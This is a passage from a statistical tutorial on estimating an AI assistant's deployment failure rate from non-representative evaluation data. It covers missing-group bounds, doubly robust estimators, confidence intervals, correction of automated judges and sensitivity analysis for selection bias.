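### Bounds for missing groups

When a group is missing, the evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest possible overall failure rates. Suppose again that 10% of deployment is agentic use and the other 90% fails at 1.5%. If agentic use never fails, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1.5% = 1.35%. If it always fails, the overall rate is 1.35% + 10% = 11.35%. A larger evaluation set with no agentic prompts would not narrow this range.

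Outside information can narrow the range. If the developer grades 100 random agentic cases from deployment and finds no failures, the agentic failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, which lowers the upper end to 1.65%. Assuming that agentic use fails about as often as chat would be less safe, since public chat logs have been a weak predictor of agentic failures.

The evaluator can also ask how different the missing group would have to be to change a decision. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) develops this approach for treatment effects. It describes the bias from omitted cases with two bounded parameters and uses known groups as benchmarks. Here, the overall failure rate is 1.35% plus a tenth of the agentic failure rate, so agentic use would have to fail 16.5% of the time for the overall rate to reach 3%.

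Health can serve as a benchmark for whether such a difference is plausible. Health prompts fail at 4%, about 4.6 times the combined rate of 0.875% for coding and advice in deployment. If agentic use differed from the rest of deployment by the same factor, it would fail about 6.9% of the time and the overall rate would be 2.0%. Agentic use could differ by more than this, but the comparison is more informative than a range up to 11.35%.

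### When a group has no failures

A group with a large weight is also a problem if it has no observed failures. If none of the 500 health prompts had failed, the weighted failures would have totaled 70, and the estimate would have been 0.7%. Health would have added nothing to the estimate, even though 500 successes do not show that the health failure rate is zero.

If the true rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound:

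r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is called the rule of three. For 500 prompts the bound is 0.6%, and because health makes up 20% of deployment, health failures alone could add up to 0.12 percentage points to the overall rate. In the agentic example, which has only 5 prompts, the bound is 45%, and failures could add up to 4.5 points.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this calculation to red-team benchmarks, which are sets of prompts written to provoke harmful responses. A model that never fails on the 520 prompts of AdvBench has a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of a perfect score. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

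The bound assumes independent prompts. Kaur points out that many benchmark prompts are variations on the same templates, so their outcomes are correlated. Volunteered prompts can have the same problem if a few people send most of them. Suppose the 500 health prompts came from 50 people who sent 10 each, and the correlation between outcomes for the same person was 0.1. The prompts would carry roughly as much information as 500/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 263, independent ones, and the bound would nearly double.

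A perfect score also bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur notes that without an assumption linking the benchmark to deployment, the score puts no upper bound on the deployment failure rate, because failures could be concentrated in prompts that the benchmark rarely includes.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 when measured by the words they used and 0.19 when measured with embeddings. The similarity between benchmark prompts and chat queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 by words and 0.055 by embeddings.

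These figures show that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary chat, but they don't measure overlap directly. Benchmark prompts all concern harmful requests, so they would resemble each other more than they resemble a broad mix of queries in any case. The similarity of chat queries to each other would be a useful comparison and is probably low too. Kaur also cautions that the results don't measure how close the benchmarks are to the real attacks they are meant to imitate. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security vendor with a commercial interest in how companies test AI systems. The zero-failure calculations are easy to verify independently, but the similarity figures depend on the choice of data and measures.

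### Trimming and the shared population

Evaluators often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping the kinds of case that the evaluation set covers badly. The remaining cases may give a precise estimate, but of a different quantity. If the evaluator drops agentic use, the estimate of 1.5% applies only to the other 90% of deployment. If the evaluator also drops health because it has the largest weight, the estimate falls to 0.875%, the rate for coding and advice. The trimmed rate matches the rate for all of deployment only if the dropped cases fail as often as the rest, and the prompts that volunteers avoid sending may well be the riskiest.

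With rich covariates, trimming can remove most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of cases an analyst can keep is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier divided by the chosen overlap limit. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies the source of 98% of prompts in a pool with equal numbers from evaluation and deployment. If the evaluator keeps only prompts whose true probability of coming from deployment is between 10% and 90%, the overlap limit is 10%, and at most 2%/10% = 20% of the pool remains.

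Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. They wanted to explain why prediction models get worse in new settings, such as a model of employment status that was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, but 61% accurate in Maryland. They define a shared distribution that gives the most weight to cases that are common in both settings:

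p_shared(x) ∝ p_S(x)p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)).

Any kind of case missing from either setting gets no weight. For the assistant, the shared population is 36.5% coding, 53.8% advice and 9.7% health. The failure rate in this population is 1.11%, and the effective sample size rises to about 8,080. This estimate is more precise than the one for deployment, but no actual group of users has this mix of prompts.

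The shared population is more useful for explaining a difference between two rates. Cai and colleagues split the change from source to target into three parts: the change from the source mix to the shared mix, the change in failure rates among shared cases, and the change from the shared mix to the target mix. If ignorability holds, the second part is zero, and the assistant's raw rate of 0.85% rises by 0.26 points with the move to the shared mix and by another 0.39 points with the move to the deployment mix. If urgency is unrecorded and deployment health prompts actually fail at 7%, the three parts are 0.26, 0.29 and 0.70 points, for a total of 1.25.

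Measuring the middle part requires graded cases from deployment. Cai and colleagues had some, but an evaluator with only volunteered data has none.

An evaluator who trims or uses a shared population should state which cases the estimate covers, their share of deployment, and the range of possible failure rates for all of deployment. For the assistant with missing agentic use, the evaluator would report a failure rate of 1.5% for the 90% of deployment that the data covers and a range of 1.35% to 11.35% for all of deployment, before allowing for sampling error.

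## Computing the failure rate and its confidence interval

Once the evaluator has weights and knows which parts of deployment they cover, the rate is easy to compute with any of four common estimators. Some estimators rely on the weights, some on a model of which cases fail, and some on both, so they differ in how much an error in the weights or the model affects the estimate. All four assume ignorability, so none corrects for an unrecorded factor such as urgency.

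### Weighting the observed failures

The weighted mean adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of cases:

(1/n) Σ w(x_i)L_i.

In the running example this is 150/10,000, or 1.5%. The weighted mean is easy to explain and needs no model of failure, and with correct weights it is right on average at any sample size. But errors in the weights directly change the estimate. Suppose a badly fitted classifier gives health prompts a weight of 2 instead of 4. The weighted failures then total 10 + 60 + 40 = 110, and the estimate falls to 1.1%.

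The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead:

Σ w(x_i)L_i / Σ w(x_i).

The faulty weights sum to 9,000, so the self-normalised failure rate is 110/9,000, or 1.22%. This is only slightly better than the plain weighted mean, because health prompts still count for too little relative to the others. But self-normalised failure and success rates always add up to 100%. With the same weights, the plain weighted mean gives a failure rate of 1.1% and a success rate of 88.9%, which add up to 90%.

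An evaluator who knows the weights only up to a constant has to use the self-normalised form. This form has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Like raking, it also hides gaps in coverage, so the evaluator should check the average weight first.

Normalising the weights makes the largest absolute difference when the outcome is a score on a wide scale. If every response scores 80 out of 100 and the weights average 0.7 instead of 1, the unnormalised weighted mean is 56 and the self-normalised mean is 80.

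### Averaging an outcome model over deployment

The evaluator can also do without weights. An outcome model, written m̂(x), predicts the chance of failure from the covariates. The evaluator fits it on the graded cases and averages its predictions over n_T deployment cases, which nobody has to grade:

(1/n_T) Σ m̂(x_j).

In the simplest version, the prediction for each case is the failure rate observed in its group. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. For the assistant it gives 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.5%, which is the weighting calculation in a different order.

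Post-stratification works badly when the groups are small. Suppose the evaluator splits the health prompts by language, and two of the languages have 10 prompts each, one with a single failure and the other with none. Post-stratification would estimate their failure rates as 10% and 0%. Multilevel regression with post-stratification treats the languages as related and pulls each estimate toward the rate the model predicts for health prompts in general. If that rate is 4%, and the model gives it the weight of 40 prompts, the estimates become (1 + 1.6)/50 = 5.2% and (0 + 1.6)/50 = 3.2%.

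The model estimates from the differences between languages how strongly to pull each language's failure rate toward the average, so an evaluator can use many more groups than with simple post-stratification. But a language in which the assistant really fails 10% of the time will get an estimate of about 5%. If that language is much more common in deployment than among volunteers, the estimated overall failure rate will be too low.

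More flexible models, such as boosted decision trees or neural networks, can use the text of the prompt. An outcome model is useful when the weights would be extreme, because no single failure can dominate the estimate. But it will predict a failure rate for agentic prompts even if the data used to fit it contained none, and its output won't show that this rate is an extrapolation.

Failures are also rare. With only 85 to learn from, a regularized model will probably understate the differences between groups. Suppose it predicts failure rates of 0.6% for coding, 1.2% for everyday advice and 3% for health. The average over deployment is then 0.2 × 0.6% + 0.6 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.44%.

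### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's average and uses the weighted evaluation data to correct it:

(1/n_T) Σ m̂(x_j) + (1/n_S) Σ w(x_i)[L_i − m̂(x_i)].

The term in square brackets is a residual, the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. The weighted residuals estimate how far off the model's average prediction is in deployment.

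| Kind of prompt | Failures | Predicted failures | Residual | Weight | Weighted residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30 | 36 | −6 | 1/3 | −2 |
| Everyday advice | 35 | 42 | −7 | 12/7 | −12 |
| Health | 20 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| All | 85 | 93 | −8 | | 6 |

The weighted residuals total 0.06 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 1.44% to 1.5%. The outcome model was wrong for all three groups, but because the weights were correct, this adjustment completely removed the resulting error from the estimate.

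If the health weight is wrongly set to 2, the weighted residuals sum to −2 − 12 + 10 = −4, and the estimate is 1.44% − 0.04% = 1.4%.

| Estimator | Correct weights | Health weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Self-normalised weighted mean | 1.5% | 1.22% |
| Outcome model | 1.44% | 1.44% |
| Doubly robust | 1.5% | 1.4% |

With the wrong weight, the doubly robust estimate is much better than weighting alone but slightly worse than the outcome model alone. The wrong weight halves the upward correction for health but leaves the downward corrections for coding and advice unchanged. An evaluator would have had no way of knowing that the outcome model alone was the better choice here.

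#### The product of the errors

Write ŵ(x) for the estimated weight and m(x) for the true chance of failure. If the evaluator fitted both the weights and the outcome model on other data, the doubly robust estimator is wrong on average by

E_S[(ŵ(x) − w(x)) · (m(x) − m̂(x))].

In the example, only the health weight is wrong, and it is too low by 2. The model's prediction for health is too low by 1 percentage point, and health makes up 5% of the source. The error is therefore −2 × 1 × 0.05 = −0.1 points, which is the difference between 1.4% and 1.5%. For the weighted mean, the full failure rate of 4% replaces the 1-point prediction error, so the error is four times as large.

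The product is zero wherever either factor is zero, so a model that is wrong only about coding and weights that are wrong only about health cause no error in the estimate. If both are badly wrong on the same prompts, the doubly robust estimate can be worse than weighting alone. For example, if the model predicted a 10% failure rate for health and the health weight was still 2, the doubly robust estimate would be 2.1%, which is further from 1.5% than the 1.1% from weighting alone.

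Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) prove in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* that the usual confidence interval is valid if the typical error in the weights, multiplied by the typical error in the outcome model, shrinks faster than 1/√n as the number of cases, n, grows. With 10,000 cases, 1/√n is 0.01, and two errors of 0.1 multiply to the same value. The evaluator can therefore use two models whose errors shrink fairly slowly, whereas weighting alone would need the error in the weights to shrink faster than 1/√n by itself.

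With double robustness, only one of the two models has to be right for the estimate to be accurate in large samples, but the theorem about intervals also requires the errors of both models to approach zero as the sample grows.

#### Cross-fitting

The evaluator should fit the outcome model on different cases from those used to compute its residuals. Otherwise, a flexible model could memorize which of the 10,000 responses failed. All the residuals would then be zero, and the estimator would make no correction even if the model predicted poorly on new prompts.

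Cross-fitting avoids this without wasting data. The evaluator splits the evaluation set into parts, for example five, fits the outcome model and the weights on four of them, and computes the residuals on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, then average the five estimates. In the version that Guerdan and colleagues use, every round can use the whole deployment sample, because it has no outcomes to overfit.

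With 85 failures, each model trains on about 68 of them. It is sensible to spread the failures evenly over the five parts and to keep each user's prompts in one part, so that a model can't learn about a held-out prompt from its near-copies.

### The confidence interval

When the covariates are a few groups and the deployment shares are known, the variance of the estimate is

Σ q_k² · p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k,

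where q_k is a group's share of deployment, p_k its failure rate and n_k its number of graded cases. Statisticians call the square root of this sum the stratified standard error.

| Kind of prompt | q_k² | p_k(1 − p_k) | n_k | Variance, in squared percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.04 | 0.0050 | 6,000 | 0.0003 |
| Everyday advice | 0.36 | 0.0099 | 3,500 | 0.0102 |
| Health | 0.04 | 0.0384 | 500 | 0.0307 |
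| All | | | | 0.0412 |

The standard error is √0.0412, or 0.20 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 1.5% ± 1.96 × 0.20, or about 1.1% to 1.9%. Health prompts account for three quarters of the variance, so grading more of them would narrow the interval far more than grading another few thousand coding prompts.

A common shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the formula for a simple proportion. This gives √(0.015 × 0.985/5,276), or 0.17 points, which is too small because it amounts to using the stratified formula with a failure rate of 1.5% in every group. For health, that replaces 0.0384 with 0.0148, which makes the largest part of the variance 2.6 times too small. A better shortcut is to divide the failure rate by the square root of the effective number of failures, which was 53. This gives 1.5%/√53, or 0.21 points.

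For the doubly robust estimator, Guerdan and colleagues' variance formula amounts to

(variance of m̂(x) across deployment cases)/n_T + (1/n_S²) Σ w(x_i)²[L_i − m̂(x_i)]².

The residual term again gives a standard error of 0.20 points for the assistant. An outcome model narrows the interval only if it predicts individual failures well, and knowing the topic does little to predict which of 500 health prompts will fail. Double robustness therefore protects against bias here but does not improve precision.

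The interval is also symmetric, which suits rare failures poorly. Computing it for the logarithm of the rate and converting back gives about 1.15% to 1.96%. With only a few failures, the two intervals would differ more, and the lower end of the symmetric one could fall below zero.

#### Uncertainty in the weights

The calculation so far treats the deployment shares as exact. If they are estimated from 400 random deployment prompts, as in the earlier example, they contribute a standard error of 0.06 points. The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard error is √(0.20² + 0.06²) = 0.21 points.

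When the evaluator uses fitted weights without an outcome model, the confidence interval has no simple formula, so the evaluator usually bootstraps it. The evaluator draws a new evaluation set and a new deployment sample from the old ones with replacement, refits the weights, and recomputes the failure rate. After about a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling duplicates some records, and all copies of a record should stay in the same part during cross-fitting.

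The bootstrap shows how much the weights depend on which prompts happened to be in the data. A missing covariate or a usage report from the wrong year affects every bootstrap resample in the same way, so neither widens the interval.

#### Several prompts from one user

The formulas also assume independent cases. In the earlier example, where 50 people sent all 500 health prompts, correlated outcomes multiplied the variance by 1.9. Applying that factor to the health prompts alone raises the standard error of the overall rate from 0.20 to 0.26 percentage points and widens the interval to about 1.0% to 2.0%.

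The evaluator can account for the correlation without knowing its size by adding up each user's weighted residuals, then computing the variance from these totals as if each user were a single case. In the bootstrap, they can resample users instead of prompts. Both methods become unreliable when there are few users or when one user supplies a large share of the weighted failures. Repeated responses to a prompt also need to be grouped, because generating ten replies to each prompt gives a more accurate failure rate for that prompt but doesn't add any new prompts.

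### Using an automated judge

Human grading is expensive, so evaluators often have a language model judge whether each response is a failure. A developer can run this judge on far more deployment responses than people could read. But the judge makes mistakes, so the share of responses it flags can differ from the failure rate.

#### Why prediction-powered inference needs weights

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a judge using a smaller set of cases that people have also graded:

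(average verdict on unlabeled cases) + (average of L minus the verdict on labeled cases).

The method assumes that the labeled cases are a random sample of the same population as the unlabeled ones. If they are, the method is valid even with a poor judge, and a good judge makes the interval narrower. Volunteered data violates this assumption, so the correction measures the judge's average error in S instead of in T.

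Suppose a judge flags 0.6% of coding responses, 1.2% of advice responses and 3% of health responses, matching the outcome model's predictions. It flags 1.44% of responses in deployment. In the evaluation set it flags 93 responses, compared with 85 true failures, so the correction is −0.08 percentage points and the estimate is 1.36%. The 1.44% was already too low, and the correction lowers it further because the judge flags too many coding and advice responses, and volunteers sent so many of those prompts.

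Weighting each case in the correction by w(x) fixes this, changing −0.08 to +0.06 and giving an estimate of 1.5%. This is the doubly robust estimator with the judge's verdict in place of the outcome model. Guerdan and colleagues extend this by using the judge's rating as one of the inputs to an outcome model fitted on human ratings. If the judge's rating is uninformative, fitting can remove its influence on the model's predictions.

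#### Correcting for the judge's error rates

An older approach uses the detector formula from the discussion of label shift, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

(f − b)/(a − b),

where a and b are the shares of failures and successes that the judge flags, and f is the share of all deployment responses it flags. For a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of successes, f would be 2.3% if the assistant's true failure rate were 1.5%.

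Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in a and b. In the notation used here, and leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance is

[f(1 − f)/n + r²a(1 − a)/n_1 + (1 − r)²b(1 − b)/n_0]/(a − b)²,

where r is the corrected failure rate, n the number of responses judged, and n_1 and n_0 the numbers of failures and successes that people graded in order to calibrate the judge.

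As with the detector, when failures are rare, most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the uncertainty in b. With 1,000 graded successes, the uncertainty in b alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.35 points. Lee and colleagues also derive an approximately optimal split of the grading budget, which for this judge is about 13 successes for every failure.

They tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, using 10% of the votes for calibration and repeating the split 100 times. For six models, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on this data was accurate enough to give a lower variance than using the same human labels directly on test cases, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

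The judge must be even more accurate when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1.5%, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge equally accurate on failures and successes must be right about 98.6% of the time to beat direct human grading, even with unlimited responses to judge.

#### When the judge's error rates change

Lee and colleagues compared their estimator with prediction-powered inference and other methods when the calibration and test data had different true rates. They held test accuracy at 50% and varied calibration accuracy from 25% to 75%. Only the estimator based on a and b stayed unbiased. But the simulation kept a and b the same in both datasets, an assumption that favors this estimator.

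A change in the mix of prompts can break that assumption even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures on every topic but wrongly flags 0.5% of coding successes, 1% of advice successes and 3% of health successes. Its overall false alarm rate is then 0.80% in the evaluation set and 1.29% in deployment, where health is more common. The judge flags 2.62% of deployment responses. Correcting that figure with the evaluation set's false alarm rate gives an estimated failure rate of 2.0%, when the true rate is 1.5%.

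Applying the correction within each topic and averaging over the deployment shares gives 1.5% again. Lee and colleagues discuss a similar extension, in which the judge's errors also depend on features such as the length and style of the response. An evaluator should therefore be wary of using the judge's error rates from another dataset or from an older model's responses. If a newer model's failures are subtler, the judge will probably miss more of them, and the corrected rate will be too low.

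### A test with known answers

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimators in a setting close to an evaluator's, where the goal was to estimate the average rating a target population would give to an AI system's responses. Their raters differed from that population, the conversations differed from those in the target, and some raters dropped out. To help the outcome model, they used "persona" ratings, which a language model produces when told to rate as a person with given characteristics would.

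Because nobody knows the true answer in real data of this kind, they built three datasets in which they did. One was fully synthetic, and the other two started from real conversations:

- PRISM supplied 1,000 conversations, with helpfulness ratings from 1 to 100. In the source, researchers had steered users toward controversial topics, and in the target they had not. GPT-5 produced the ratings that served as human ones.
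- DICES supplied 300 conversations with 25 human ratings each, for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Source conversations involved one type of harm and target conversations several.

For both, Guerdan and colleagues gave the target raters the demographic mix of the US population. They converted each exchange to an embedding, which they shortened to 15 numbers. They varied the difference between source and target, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings, and ran 40 trials per setting. The table shows averages over these settings. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value.

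| Estimator | PRISM error (points of 100) | PRISM coverage | DICES error (scale of 1 to 4) | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of source ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighted mean | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Outcome model | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Prediction-powered inference, recalibrated (RePPI) | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
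| Doubly robust, weights from separate models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights from the Riesz loss | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

On PRISM, weighting alone produced about twenty times as much error as no correction. The error hardly varied from trial to trial, which suggests a systematic cause rather than the high variance that Guerdan and colleagues warn about when weighting text data. Their weighted mean is unnormalised, so weights whose average is too low or too high could alone produce an error this large on a 100-point scale. They did not test a self-normalised version. In the doubly robust estimator, the weights multiply residuals that are close to zero on average, so the same mistake matters much less.

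Weighting also did worse than the plain average on DICES. It did better on the synthetic data, with an error of 0.48 compared with 0.73, though none of its intervals contained the true value there either.

The outcome model's estimates had small errors, but its confidence intervals were far too narrow because they did not account for the possibility that the model was wrong. The doubly robust estimator had the best coverage on all three datasets, but it needed good weights. Guerdan and colleagues first modeled the density ratio and the chance of dropping out separately and divided one by the other. Fitting the combined weight directly with the Riesz loss instead raised coverage on DICES from 32% to 86%.

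Even 86% coverage is below the nominal 95%. On both PRISM and DICES, coverage was adequate when the persona ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ratings. Real language models fell short of this on DICES, with correlations of 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. With their ratings, the doubly robust estimator still had better coverage than recalibrated prediction-powered inference.

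On synthetic data, some of the simpler estimators had better coverage as more raters dropped out, but only because the remaining raters happened to resemble the target more closely. When a crude estimate matches a known rate once, it may likewise be because two biases canceled.

The experiments did not test rare failures, where outcome models have far fewer failures to learn from. They also relied on the assumption that the recorded features of raters and conversations account for both selection and dropout. The ranking of the estimators is still useful evidence for choosing among them, but the figures may overstate coverage on volunteered data.

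### When only some outcomes are observed

Covariate shift combined with missing outcomes, as when raters drop out, is the problem that Ulichney and Coston study. Both papers arrive at essentially the same estimator, which multiplies each residual's weight by D/π(X), the earlier correction for ungraded cases:

(1/n_T) Σ m̂(x_j) + (1/n_S) Σ w(x_i) · (D_i/π(x_i)) · [L_i − m̂(x_i)].

The evaluator now also has to estimate the grading probabilities π(x), and the outcome model has to correct for errors in both those probabilities and the weights.

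#### The hospital experiments

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on records from US intensive care units. They trained a prediction model at one hospital and estimated its average error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The original hospital was a fourth target, with no shift.

In their main experiment, Ulichney and Coston used real patients but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. About 30% of source patients had an observed outcome, and the researchers made outcomes progressively less likely to be observed for older patients, who were at higher risk. They compared the full estimator with a weighted mean that corrected for both problems and with two doubly robust estimators that each corrected for only one.

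The full estimator had the least bias at all three shifted hospitals. The estimator that ignored the missing outcomes overstated the error, and the overstatement grew as missingness depended more on age. The estimator that ignored the difference between hospitals was roughly unbiased at the original hospital but biased elsewhere. The weighted mean was also significantly biased, although it corrected for both the missing outcomes and the difference between hospitals.

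The advantage was smaller for total error, which counts variance as well as bias. At two of the hospitals, one of the partial corrections did about as well as the full estimator, and at the third the results were too noisy to rank the methods. A partial correction can thus be good enough when the problem it leaves uncorrected is mild, but an evaluator would have to know that in advance.

A further experiment used real laboratory results, such as a marker of heart strain, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For the heart marker at two of the hospitals, the uncorrected error and the estimate that ignored the hospital difference were both well below the full estimate. The true error for untested patients is unknown, so these gaps show that the choice of method matters but not which estimate is correct. Doctors order tests partly because of how ill a patient looks, which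 the records may not capture. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that this could violate their assumptions.

#### What happened when the assumptions failed

Ulichney and Coston then used fully synthetic data to break the assumptions one at a time, making each violation steadily worse.

| Assumption | How they broke it | Result for the full estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate weights | Moved part of the target to a region with few source cases | Least biased of the four, with the lowest total error |
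| Every kind of source case can have an observed outcome | Removed all outcomes from one end of the source distribution | Remained unbiased |
| Same outcomes given X in source and target | Changed the outcomes in the target only | Increasingly biased, about as much as the weighted mean |
| Observed outcomes are typical given X | Let an unrecorded variable affect both the outcome and whether it was observed | Increasingly biased, though among the best of the four under mild and moderate violations |

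The result for missing outcomes is less reassuring than it looks. The cases that lost their outcomes were at the low end of the source distribution. In the paper's other synthetic experiments, the target was shifted toward the high end, and if that was also true here, few target cases resembled the ones without outcomes. An evaluator is in a much worse position if agentic use makes up 10% of deployment and their data contains no agentic prompts.

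The violations in the last two rows are more serious for volunteered data. When outcomes changed in the target, or when an unrecorded variable drove selection, every estimator became more biased as the violation grew. Combining weights with an outcome model does not prevent this bias, because both use the same graded cases and covariates. The confidence interval does not account for it either, and can remain at 1.1% to 1.9% when unrecorded urgency puts the true failure rate at 2.1%.

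## How far the answer moves if unrecorded factors drove selection

The evaluator can't tell from the evaluation set whether unrecorded factors such as urgency drove selection, so they need a sensitivity analysis. This means calculating how far the estimate would move if selection depended to a stated degree on failure, and how strong that dependence would have to be to change a decision.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

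Suppose a deployment has a million prompts, 200,000 of them about health, and the 500 volunteered health prompts come from those 200,000. Two quite different deployments would produce the same data.

| | Volunteers are typical | Failures are half as likely as successes to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Health failures in deployment | 8,000 (4%) | 15,385 (7.7%) |
| Share of failures volunteered | 0.25% | 0.13% |
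| Share of successes volunteered | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| Volunteered failures | 20 | 20 |
| Volunteered successes | 480 | 480 |

The evaluator has 500 graded health prompts and perhaps an ungraded log of all 200,000. These data would be the same for either deployment, because the two differ only in how often the ungraded prompts fail. Adding covariates doesn't remove the problem, since one can construct two such deployments within every combination of covariate values.

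Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, call ignorability "perhaps never strictly satisfied" and give an example from medicine. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that dietary carotenoids lower the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a randomized trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. The most likely explanation is that people who take vitamins are healthier and better off to begin with, and the studies had not fully adjusted for this.

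Selection can depend on failure even if nobody decides what to submit based on whether the model failed. In the earlier example, volunteers held back urgent health questions, which made health failures 0.55 times as likely as health successes to enter the evaluation set.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach, which the economist Charles Manski developed, assumes nothing about the missing outcomes. It extends the bounds for a missing group to every ungraded case. If the evaluator has graded a share f of all deployment cases and found a failure rate r among them, the overall rate lies between

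f · r and f · r + (1 − f).

Statisticians call a quantity partially identified when the data confine it to a range like this but can't narrow it to one value.

If 10,000 prompts out of a million are graded and 85 fail, the failure rate for the full million could be anywhere from 0.0085% to 99.01%. Weighting by topic doesn't narrow this range, because the ungraded prompts in each topic could still all fail or all succeed. The bounds are informative only if nearly all prompts are graded. If a company graded 98% of the prompts its employees sent to an internal assistant and 1.5% of those failed, the range would be 1.47% to 3.47%.

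### Limiting how strong the selection can be

A narrower range requires an assumption about selection. Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities*, assume that every case's chance of inclusion lies between two stated limits, and find the lowest and highest averages those limits allow. For a yes-or-no outcome, the highest failure rate comes from weighting every failure as if it had the lowest allowed chance of inclusion and every success as if it had the highest. They applied the method to needles collected by a syringe tracking and testing program in New Haven.

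Coding prompts were twelve times as likely as health prompts to be volunteered, so limits applied to the whole evaluation set would have to differ by a factor of at least 12. The assistant's failure rate could then be anywhere from 0.07% to 9.3%. It is better to apply the limits within each topic, where they only have to cover selection that topic doesn't explain.

Suppose that within each topic, failures are between half and twice as likely as successes to enter the evaluation set. If the exact ratio were known, the evaluator would divide the observed odds of failure by it. Here only a range is assumed, so the evaluator divides by each end of it, 1/2 and 2.

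| Kind of prompt | Observed odds of failure | Rate if failures are twice as likely to enter | Rate if failures are half as likely to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30/5,970 = 0.0050 | 0.25% | 1.00% |
| Everyday advice | 35/3,465 = 0.0101 | 0.50% | 1.98% |
| Health | 20/480 = 0.0417 | 2.04% | 7.69% |
| All, by deployment share | | 0.76% | 2.93% |

For health, halving the odds gives 0.0208, which is a rate of 0.0208/1.0208 = 2.04%. Doubling them gives 0.0833, a rate of 7.69%. Weighting the three topics' rates by their deployment shares gives a range of 0.76% to 2.93%, instead of the single estimate of 1.5%.

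If the evaluator has reason to think that volunteers withhold or over-report only health failures, the range narrows to 1.1–2.2%. Knowing the direction of selection helps even more. If volunteers may hold back difficult prompts but have no reason to send extra ones, the lower limit rises to 1.5%.

*An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) builds such knowledge into the calculation, along with response rates and population averages of covariates. Its main example is UK Biobank, a health study whose more than 500,000 participants differ from the rest of the population in education, health and age. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) tightens the limits in another way, by assuming that the outcome has a symmetric or single-peaked distribution. That assumption might suit a severity score, but it does not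 help with a yes-or-no failure indicator.

#### Adding sampling error

The range of 0.76% to 2.93% doesn't account for chance variation in the observed failure rates. To include it, the evaluator can compute a 95% interval at each end and keep the outer limits, which gives about 0.55% to 3.7%. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) distinguishes an interval that covers the entire range from one that covers only the true value. The second kind can be slightly narrower because the true rate can't be at both ends at once.

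When the weights are fitted, Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya use the bootstrap and compute, for each resample, the lowest and highest failure rates that the assumed selection allows. The interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lowest rates to the 97.5th percentile of the highest. In large samples, it covers the whole range of allowed rates at least 95% of the time. They recommend reporting the range of estimates alongside this interval, so that readers can distinguish uncertainty due to selection from uncertainty due to chance.

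Their sensitivity parameter, Λ, limits how far the odds of inclusion given both the covariates and the outcome can differ from the odds given the covariates alone, so it is not the same as the ratio in the table. When few deployment cases enter the evaluation set, the procedure can multiply every failure's weight by Λ and divide every success's weight by Λ, so the ratio between them can reach Λ². A ratio of 2 therefore corresponds to a Λ of about 1.41, which gives a range of 0.76% to 2.96%. The upper end is slightly higher because the procedure doesn't hold the topic shares fixed. Setting Λ to 2 by mistake would give 0.38% to 5.7%.

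### The ratio that would change a decision

A reader who thinks that a ratio of 2 is too generous or too strict needs to see others.

| Largest ratio allowed, in either direction | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignorability) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.01% | 2.22% |
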